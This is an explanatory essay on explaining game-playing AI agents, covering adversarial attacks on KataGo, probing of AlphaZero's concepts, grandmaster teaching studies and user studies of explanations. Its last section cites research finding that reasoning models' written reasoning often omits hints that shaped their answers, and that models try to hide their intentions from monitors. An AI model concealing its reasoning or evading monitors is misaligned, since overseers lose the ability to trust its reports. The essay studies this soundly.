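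Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on positions from such attacks, the second alternated between training an attacker and training the defender, and the third replaced the usual type of network with a transformer. New attackers trained against each defended program won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of their games respectively, mostly with new versions of the same encirclement. The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but the programs had not learned to judge encircled groups correctly in general. The transformer's losses also suggest that the usual type of network is not the only cause of the weakness.

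A network's success against the 2023 attack is therefore poor evidence that it is safe. Anyone who claims a 2026 version has overcome the weakness should be able to show that a new attacker trained against that version fails to beat it.

### Looking for chess concepts inside AlphaZero

The remaining test is whether the ideas in an explanation correspond to anything in the agent. McGrath and co-authors, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network.

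The main part of the network has 20 layers. When the network receives a position, each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into a new set, called the layer's *activity*. The researchers selected positions from 100,000 games between humans and calculated the value of each concept in each position. The concepts were the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 others that the researchers had programmed themselves. A simple concept is whether the side to move has both its bishops, which has a value of 1 or 0. A more complicated one is Stockfish 8's score for how safe the kings are.

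They then trained a probe for each concept. If z is the activity of one layer, the probe for a numerical concept is

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b,

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until g(z) is as close as possible to the concept's value. A penalty on large weights encourages the probe to use few of the numbers. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the result into a probability. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed throughout. The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 other positions, and repeated the process for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different points in training.

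A probe can succeed even if the network has done nothing useful, because some concepts are easy to calculate from the board. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. These probes did badly on many concepts, so AlphaZero's training must have made the information easier to read.

Many concepts were hard to detect in about the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, the probes' accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and usually levelled off by the tenth. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, yet its network contained information about material, mobility, king safety and many other things that players talk about. This is encouraging for players' explanations because it means an agent can develop something like their concepts without learning from human players.

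The resemblance was partial, and for some concepts it decreased with further training. Stockfish's score for threats became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger. After about 100,000 training steps, its score for material also became harder to read from the later layers. McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to break the network's activity into recurring patterns, but they could not explain most of those in the later layers. Human concepts seem to describe the early layers better than the layers closest to the choice of move.

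McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe's score was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to allow for this, because its search automatically looks further during an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so they suggest that its network has to look ahead a little itself. If so, a player who says that the network "just evaluates the position" would be slightly wrong.

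### What Kramnik saw

Kramnik compared AlphaZero's play at four stages of its training before he had seen the other results in the paper. The researchers arranged 100 games between each pair of neighbouring versions. The version at 32,000 steps won every game against the one at 16,000. The version at 64,000 won 79 games against the one at 32,000, drew 20 and lost one. The version at 128,000 won 52 games against the one at 64,000, drew 20 and lost 8, though these figures add up to only 80 games.

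In Kramnik's view, the earliest version judged the value of the pieces crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges, while the next judged it well. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he thought AlphaZero became somewhat better at everything, but mainly at king safety when the two sides had different kinds of pieces or advantages. The 32,000-step version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It would accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material.

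The researchers compared this with what best predicted the network's evaluation at each stage. They fitted the formula

estimated evaluation = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b),

where the c's are six of Stockfish's scores, for example for material and king safety, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material and space had detectable weights after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from about 32,000. In a separate calculation using only the numbers of pieces, the relative values of the pieces approached those in chess books after 128,000 steps.

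Kramnik's account fits this sequence, and he could not have adjusted it to match the other results because he gave it without knowing them. But many chess teachers would expect a beginner to learn what the pieces are worth before learning how to judge an attack, so he might have described the same order from general experience. It would be more convincing if he could tell which stage of training each of a set of unlabeled games came from.

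He was also explaining a single training run, and the paper shows that different runs can produce different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply by bringing out a knight, which leads to the Berlin defence that Kramnik made fashionable, or by pushing the a-pawn. Many players consider the two about equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Before any search, two of the networks gave the knight move probabilities of 93 and 89 per cent, while the other two gave it 6 and 8 per cent and strongly favoured the pawn move. A player who had studied one of the first two could have written a convincing explanation of why AlphaZero favours the Berlin, but it would have been false of the other two networks.

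### Why a readable concept may not be a used one

A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. For example, when Maia-2 blundered, probes could detect the threats its moves failed to address. McGrath and colleagues say that methods like theirs find correlations, not causes.

They also found a likely case in AlphaZero. Stockfish has a score called *imbalance*, which adjusts the value of pieces according to which others are on the board. A probe could read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last layer, and the score had almost no weight in the formula for the evaluation. The network probably wasn't using imbalance directly to evaluate positions. It could still have used it to compute something else, and the small weight doesn't rule that out, because the formula only approximates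 what the network does.

Aðalsteinn Pálsson studied this problem more directly in his doctoral thesis at Reykjavík University, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024). He described methods for comparing how well probes can read a concept with how important the concept is to the agent, and found that the two were "only moderately correlated". He also examined what Stockfish's neural network has learned and how it differs from the old hand-written evaluation.

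A moderate correlation is easy to overestimate. If the correlation between probe accuracy and a concept's importance to the agent were 0.5, for example, probe accuracy would account for only a quarter of the variation in importance. A researcher who presented the ten concepts with the highest probe accuracy as the agent's main considerations would probably include several that hardly mattered.

To confirm a player's explanation such as "it pushed the pawn because of the king", the researcher has to interfere with the network as well as find "king safety" with a probe. The researcher can remove, weaken or strengthen the part of the network's activity that carries the concept, and see whether the move changes in the same position. The player's reason has much better support if the agent stops pushing the pawn when the information is removed, and a similar disturbance elsewhere has no effect.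 Even then, the probe may have found something that only tends to accompany king safety, such as the number of pawns in front of the king.

### Finding concepts that players lack

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that chess players did not have and then teach them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity z, given by a list of weights v that assigns each position a score v·z. They looked for concepts that motivate a plan lasting several moves, so they used AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

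When AlphaZero searches, it settles on one continuation and rejects others. Let z⁺ be the network's activity after a given number of moves in the chosen continuation, and z⁻ its activity at the same point in an inferior one. The method looks for

the v with the smallest total of |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step.

The concept must be at least as strong throughout the line AlphaZero prefers as in the one it rejects, and should involve as few parts of the network as possible. If a plan aims to avoid something, the concept must instead be no stronger in the preferred line than in the rejected one. The researchers added more inferior lines that branch off later, to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless direction.

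Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves, because an idea that only the stronger version had learned was likely to be complex. They searched for concepts in two late layers, where the network's activity varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for grandmasters' games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer). They take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games, though they describe the count as only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

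Most of the directions they found were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. The first was *teachability*. For each concept, they collected positions that fitted it. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. They kept a concept if the student did better on the test after training on the concept's positions than after training on random ones. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

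The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero patterns gave a smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

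The novelty filter compares games, which may not show everything that players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but never play it, because it is too risky against a human opponent or because the position seldom arises. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any complex concept may be closely related to known ones, such as a material sacrifice, and that novelty is partly subjective. They argue that a familiar idea can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces.

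### Teaching four grandmasters

The team then worked with four leading grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

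| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The last column is calculated from the scores. The journal prints +16 for the third grandmaster, which is a rounding difference, but +6 for the fourth, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent).

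They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the standard error describes the variation among the 13 concepts, eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average would make it at least about 0.32. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors, instead of the seven that would make chance a very unlikely explanation. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

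The scores are hard to interpret mainly because the study had no control group of players. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster would know that the solution was unlikely to be the obvious move, and could score better just by looking for less obvious ones. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that grandmasters routinely look for non-obvious ideas and so should be less influenced by this than weaker players. That is reasonable, but one grandmaster found none of the 12 solutions at first and five afterwards, and that gain could easily have come from looking for a different kind of move.

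The project already included a suitable control, in which the student network trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as well as on positions from the concept. The researchers could have shown other grandmasters a mixed selection of AlphaZero's surprising moves, then given them the same final puzzles. If both groups had improved equally, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not the particular concepts. However, few people play at this level and the puzzles took a lot of time, so even a small control group would have been hard to arrange.

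### What the grandmasters learned

The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One wrote that a position was "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do". These comments express appreciation and surprise but give little idea of what a player could now say about the agent.

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on a concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the grandmaster suggested developing a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had suggested. The detour weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. According to Schut and colleagues,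 the same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved.

In this example, we can test a proposed reason by changing one feature of the position. If AlphaZero sacrifices the queen because of the advanced pawn, it should not make the sacrifice when the pawn is back on its original square. The published analysis shows that the pawn affects whether the sacrifice works, which explains why the move is good. Running AlphaZero on the altered position would show whether the pawn also determines its choice.

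The link between this puzzle and the others for the same concept is much harder to identify. In another puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and prepares to give up a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using weaknesses in the opponent's position for strategic and defensive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, which describes much of good chess. They admit that it isn't clear what makes the examples a distinct concept, and they warn that their explanations may not capture it fully. Their graph of how the concept relates to known ones links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

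The grandmasters may therefore have learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves without anyone being able to say what they had learned. On the tests above, their scores are evidence that they could predict its moves in new positions. The positions were well chosen, since a weaker version of AlphaZero had to mostly miss a concept for it to be included, and the players' low initial scores confirm that the moves were not obvious. But the study never checked whether a grandmaster's written reason matched the direction in the network that it had used to select the puzzles.

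*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint from the same team, gives the grandmasters' scores as percentages, which makes it easy to miss that one puzzle out of 12 is worth about eight percentage points. The journal version gives the number of puzzles solved. The preprint names the four players, while the journal version withholds their names and individual answers for privacy. The preprint also includes an example of a grandmaster failing to learn a concept, and a test of whether amplifying a concept inside the network changes AlphaZero's moves. Such a test can provide evidence about whether the agent uses a concept, which the puzzle scores cannot show.

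Schut and colleagues suggest that future studies let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. Roycroft could do this with his database. Trying moves this way would let a grandmaster find out why a natural move fails, instead of only seeing that AlphaZero rejects it. Researchers outside DeepMind would have to use an open agent such as Leela, but they could then also interfere with its network and include the control group.

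## Giving the explanation to others, and what it makes transparent

The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero could judge chess moves for themselves, but most people who might want an explanation of an agent can't judge its moves. Someone who has to decide whether to rely on an agent may play the game badly and not understand its network. An expert player's account may then be all they have, and they would have no good way to check it.

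People given a player's explanation might become better at describing the agent or predicting it, or just more willing to trust it. Researchers have measured all three, and one can improve without the others. Most of the explanations in their experiments came from software, so the results apply to players' explanations only by analogy.

### Describing the agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game that the researchers built. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack something in one of four quarters of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. Participants predicted the target,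 then saw the agent's choice and, in three of the four groups, an explanation.

One group saw *reward bars*. The agent had learned to predict its future score separately for six kinds of event, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. If Q₁(s, a) to Q₆(s, a) are these predictions for taking action a in situation s, then

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a),

and the agent picks the action with the largest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack should earn 120 points for a destroyed fort but cost 50 in damage to friends. Its total of 70 beats a safe attack worth 60, and the bars show the 120 and the 50 as well as the total. A second group saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the objects whose properties most affect the predictions. A third group saw both displays, and a control group saw neither.

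At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen both displays gave significantly better descriptions than the control group, but seeing only one display did not produce a significant improvement. The bars also showed that the agent wrongly predicted large penalties for hurting its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

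The scoring may have slightly favoured the groups with bars. One of the four main ideas that earned credit was that the agent maximises its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so a participant could get some of the credit by repeating the introduction.

Nobody got better at predicting the agent over the 14 decisions. At three of them, the people with both displays predicted worst and the control group predicted best. At one of these three, a control participant correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen. All four groups did worse than random guessing when the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, which is the kind of move people most want explained.

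The reward bars show the numbers the agent compares, so a more faithful explanation would be hard to make. Participants could use them to describe the agent but not to predict its actions. A player's summary, such as "it hates risking its friends", would be easier to remember at the next decision, but it would leave out the numbers that determine the agent's choice when its options are close.

### Why it didn't build a barracks

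Predictions did improve in Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. The researchers started with a hand-drawn graph of cause and effect in a simplified version of StarCraft II, and their software learned the size of each effect while the agent trained. In the graph, for example, supply depots allow a larger army, which destroys more of the enemy's units and buildings.

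To answer "Why didn't it build a barracks?", the software traces the chain of effects from the action the agent took and from building a barracks, then reports where the two chains differ. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and the software estimates that three would be best, so the software's answer is that the agent built a depot to increase their number, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

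The 120 online participants were split into four groups and watched five clips. Three of the groups could ask about the agent's actions. Everyone then predicted its next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. The average score was 10.90 out of 16 with causal explanations, 8.97 with explanations that only named a relevant quantity, and 8.53 with no explanation. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. When Madumal and colleagues gave no credit for that answer, participants averaged about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 with no explanation.

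That is a useful gain, but people who received causal explanations did not rate their understanding significantly higher than the others did. A more detailed version of the explanations was also not significantly better than no explanation. The abstract lists trust among the measures that improved, but the differences in trust were not significant. The researchers suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy StarCraft player, in which case more trust would have been a bad result.

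It is hard to say why explanations helped people predict this agent and not Anderson's. The StarCraft agent had only four actions, and knowing what it needed to build next would often be enough to predict which one it would take. Anderson's participants often had to compare several similar targets.

The graph of causes describes how the game works, and the software assumes that the agent is pursuing the goals at the end of the chain. Someone who knows the game also has to draw the graph. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) try to learn it from replays instead. For each pair of quantities, their software estimates how much a change in one affects the other, accounting for the other quantities. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates fall on the same side of zero.

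Experts still had to choose the quantities, which for the small strategy game MicroRTS were the numbers of units of each type. The method assumes that nothing relevant is missing, but these counts leave out the units' positions. An apparent effect of one side's soldiers on the other's workers might depend on whether the two armies had met. In a small exploratory study, experts found the tool useful for inspecting strategies, but the study did not test whether the arrows were correct.

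### Explanations written by players

Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2021), in *Wait, But Why?*, used players' explanations of a match between humans, not one played by an agent. They showed 111 people who played Dota 2, a team strategy game, ten minutes of a professional match with its normal commentary. One group saw only the broadcast. Two other groups also had a map with markers they could click to read about 12 events. One of these groups was given summaries of what the commentators said had happened, and the other was given explanations of why it had happened, in the words of three players from roughly the top one per cent.

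| Average per group | Broadcast only | With "what" texts | With "why" texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 3.78 | 5.03 | 4.64 |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 9 | 5.10 | 5.65 | 6.20 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Compared with the broadcast-only group, the "what" group remembered more and the "why" group reported more effort. Robertson and colleagues conclude that reasons demand too much attention during a live match.

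The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, though. The "why" texts were more than three times as long, so their length could have made them tiring. The quiz covered only what had happened, such as which player landed the first attack, so people couldn't show that they had understood a reason. The researchers also excluded anyone who clicked fewer than half of the markers. The broadcast-only group had no markers, so this rule may have left the other two groups with more attentive viewers.

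The practical advice is still sensible. If a player has two minutes between battles to explain an agent to an audience, a short account of what the agent is doing will probably help more than a long theory, which can wait until after the match.

The method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to how a player would study an agent, because it uses only the situations the agent faces and the actions it takes. The software builds a decision tree that imitates the agent, finds the tests in the tree that lead to the latest action, and gives those tests to a language model, which writes an explanation.

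One of their agents is an engineer in a simulated rescue who walks past visible rubble. If the tests check only whether rooms are unexplored, the language model can infer that this agent is exploring first and will clear rubble later. Lay participants found these explanations about as helpful for predicting the next action as a human expert's, though the study could easily have missed a small difference.

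The researchers tested whether the explanations were true on agents with programmed goals, so they knew what each agent was trying to do. Players could take the same test. If they often gave convincing but false explanations of these simple agents, there would be little reason to trust their explanations of AlphaZero.

### Differences among recipients

In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024), the agent played a larger version of noughts and crosses in which four in a row wins. The 69 participants had no AI background. About half saw the original display of the agent's scores. The rest saw a version that its developers had redesigned for users who avoid risk, are less confident with computers, and like to gather a lot of information before acting. The redesign added the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing, and a list of the five moves the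 agent had rated highest on its last turn.

The redesign raised the average score for understanding from 109 to 129. It helped the intended users most, but others also gained a little. The gap between men's and women's median scores fell from 44 points to 24. However, the score counted every mention of a correct idea, so people who wrote more could score higher.

Predictions seemed to get slightly worse. At one point, the opponent's move had changed the game so much that the agent's next choice was not on the list of five. With the original display, 20 of 34 people predicted it correctly, but with the redesign only 8 of 35 did. Many relied on a list that was accurate for the previous position. A player's explanation could mislead in the same way if the listener applies it to a position where it no longer holds.

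The evidence for the two effects is about equally weak. For understanding, Hamid and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. For predictions, they tested for a change in either direction and got 0.089. Testing understanding the same way would give about 0.098.

Skill may also matter. Hamid and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Yin in which some kinds of explanation improved people's understanding of a model only in tasks they felt they knew well. Madumal and colleagues found no link between prediction scores and self-rated StarCraft experience, but they used such a simplified version of the game that experience with the real one may not have helped.

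People also want different things explained. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, its outcomes, and predictions of those outcomes. In chess, explaining a prediction would mean showing why an engine estimated a 70 per cent chance of winning, which may matter more to an engineer than to a student.

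### Justifying the strategy

In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) argue that a specialist who knows the field but not machine learning needs an agent's strategy justified in the terms of the field. A description of the network would not help a logistics planner decide whether to follow a strange recommendation.

They take their requirements from scenario planning, a method of preparing for several possible futures. The specialist should be able to see what the agent predicts, what would happen under other assumptions, what the risks are, and how well the agent's model fits the present case. If a StarCraft agent withdrew its army, for example, a good explanation would show the expected course of the game, how that compares with attacking, how often the withdrawal fails, and whether the agent has rarely been in such a position.

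This is a position paper without an experiment, and several of its authors worked at Aleph Alpha, which develops AI systems. The argument is still strong, because a specialist can challenge an explanation in familiar terms. For example, a planner may know that a bridge on the recommended route is closed, but a list of network activity would not prompt them to mention it.

The argument is weaker when the specialist cannot judge the strategy. Andrulis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually assume the expert can tell right actions from wrong ones, which was not true of AlphaGo's move 37. They also doubt that a simplified model could preserve a superhuman strategy, and the same doubt applies to a player's account, which is also a simplified model.

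A player who can run the agent can supply some of what others ask for, such as the likely continuation and what would happen if a piece stood elsewhere. Estimating the risk takes many more games than a person can study closely. The player would need to know something about the agent's training to say whether it covered similar positions.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor who must decide whether an agent is fit for use, or find out what went wrong, needs more than a good justification of its usual behaviour. For example, *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022) reports that researchers found a network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on a large letter R, which only marked the right side of the image.

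A radiologist who had to explain the network's correct diagnoses would have talked about the lungs. The explanations could all have been medically sound, but they would have missed the letter. This omission would matter most in a hospital that marked its images differently, where an auditor would want to know how the network would behave.

Players base their accounts of an agent on situations they have seen, so they can miss how it behaves in others. Go professionals studied strong programs for years without revealing the encirclement weakness. Even if an account correctly predicts an agent's play in ordinary games, that is poor evidence that it will do so in an unusual one. An auditor should therefore ask which positions the account is based on, then have someone test the agent in very different ones.

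The auditor also has to find out who is responsible. Anderson's agent, for example, was too cautious about hurting friends. A player might call it timid, which describes its tendency well enough, but the researchers traced the fault to its training. The agent had sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, and its predictions still allowed for those accidents after the random actions stopped. The researchers' explanation points to a choice that developers made and could change.

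Saying "It was timid" makes the agent sound responsible. An auditor needs to know which version acted, who trained it and chose its rewards, who approved its use, and what those people knew at the time. Most of this is in company records rather than in the agent's moves, but players can help establish what people knew. If a player had reported the behaviour months before an accident, the dated report would matter even if the player's explanation was wrong.

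### Cost, new versions and missing experts

Roycroft took months to partly master one chess ending. Few organisations would pay a specialist to study an agent for that long, and developers may replace the agent before the specialist has finished.

Even a small change to an agent can make an account of how it plays unreliable. Hamid and colleagues realised that their agent had a different amount of randomness in one of the three games, so their participants had in effect watched two agents. The researchers discarded the final descriptions of the agent's method, although its creator thought the change had made little difference. Updates to Dota 2 can also quickly change how professionals play, so Robertson and colleagues chose a recent match.

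Researchers can update an explanation with less work if they store test positions with each of the player's statements. If the player says that an engine pushes its edge pawn against a castled king, the researchers might keep 40 positions where the old version did so and run the new version on all of them. If the new version pushes the pawn in only 12, they should withdraw the statement or ask the player to look again. This test detects habits that have disappeared, but somebody still has to study the new version to find new ones.

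Some tasks have no expert players. Agents have controlled the magnets that shape the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, making thousands of adjustments a second. Physicists can judge whether the plasma has the right shape, but nobody has done the job by hand. Physicists could slow down a simulation and experiment with it, as people did with the unfamiliar games in *DiG-bench*. But they would be learning the task at the same time as they learned about the agent, without the years of practice that let a grandmaster recognise a strange move.

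### Trust without cause

A convincing explanation can do harm if it makes people trust the agent whether or not it is right. To measure this, researchers can let people accept or reject a mixture of good and bad decisions. If R is the share of the agent's right decisions that people accept and W is the share of its wrong ones, then

discrimination = R − W.

In an invented example, people without explanations accept 70 per cent of an agent's right decisions and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85 and 55 per cent. Trust has risen by 15 points, but the gap between the two rates is still 30 points, so people are no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones and now accept more mistakes. On a questionnaire about trust alone, this result would look like a success.

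People without expertise have trouble noticing a bad explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues observed that lay participants struggled to identify facts a language model had made up. Viewers also gave high ratings to *Frogger* rationales that had no connection with the agent's calculation. A famous grandmaster's name could make this worse, because listeners who can't assess the chess will probably judge the explanation by who gave it.

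Giving the listener the player's record along with the explanation would help. Someone who doesn't know chess can weigh a statement like "This player predicted 15 of the agent's last 30 surprising moves" or a list of the moves the player could not explain.

### Reading the network or asking the agent

Researchers with access to a network can look for reasons that no player could observe. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network without its usual search. On a selected set of puzzles, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Disturbing the activity linked to the square of that future move harmed the network's choice of immediate move much more than disturbing the activity linked to most other squares.

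McGrath and colleagues had suspected something similar in AlphaZero's network. Turning off Leela's search therefore doesn't seem to remove all looking ahead, at least in positions like these. Watching its moves alone would not have settled this.

But such results are hard to get, and they usually cover a small part of what a network does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models produced particular answers. They said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they were studying a simplified replacement for parts of the model, so they had to check their conclusions by interfering with the original.

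An agent built on a language model can also generate its own explanations, which takes far less effort than having expert players explain its play. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models have since had successors, so the percentages may be out of date.

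Written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation may force it to write out the steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models had much more difficulty hiding their intentions from a monitor when the task required written reasoning. The moves a game-playing agent wrote out while calculating may therefore be better evidence of its reasoning than a general remark about its style. Ericsson and Simon drew much the same distinction for people.

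Lindsey and colleagues also compared a model's explanation of its answer with its internal activity. The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, its reply was that it had added the ones, carried the one, and then added the tens, which is the method people learn at school. A person trying to explain the model's answer would probably have said the same.
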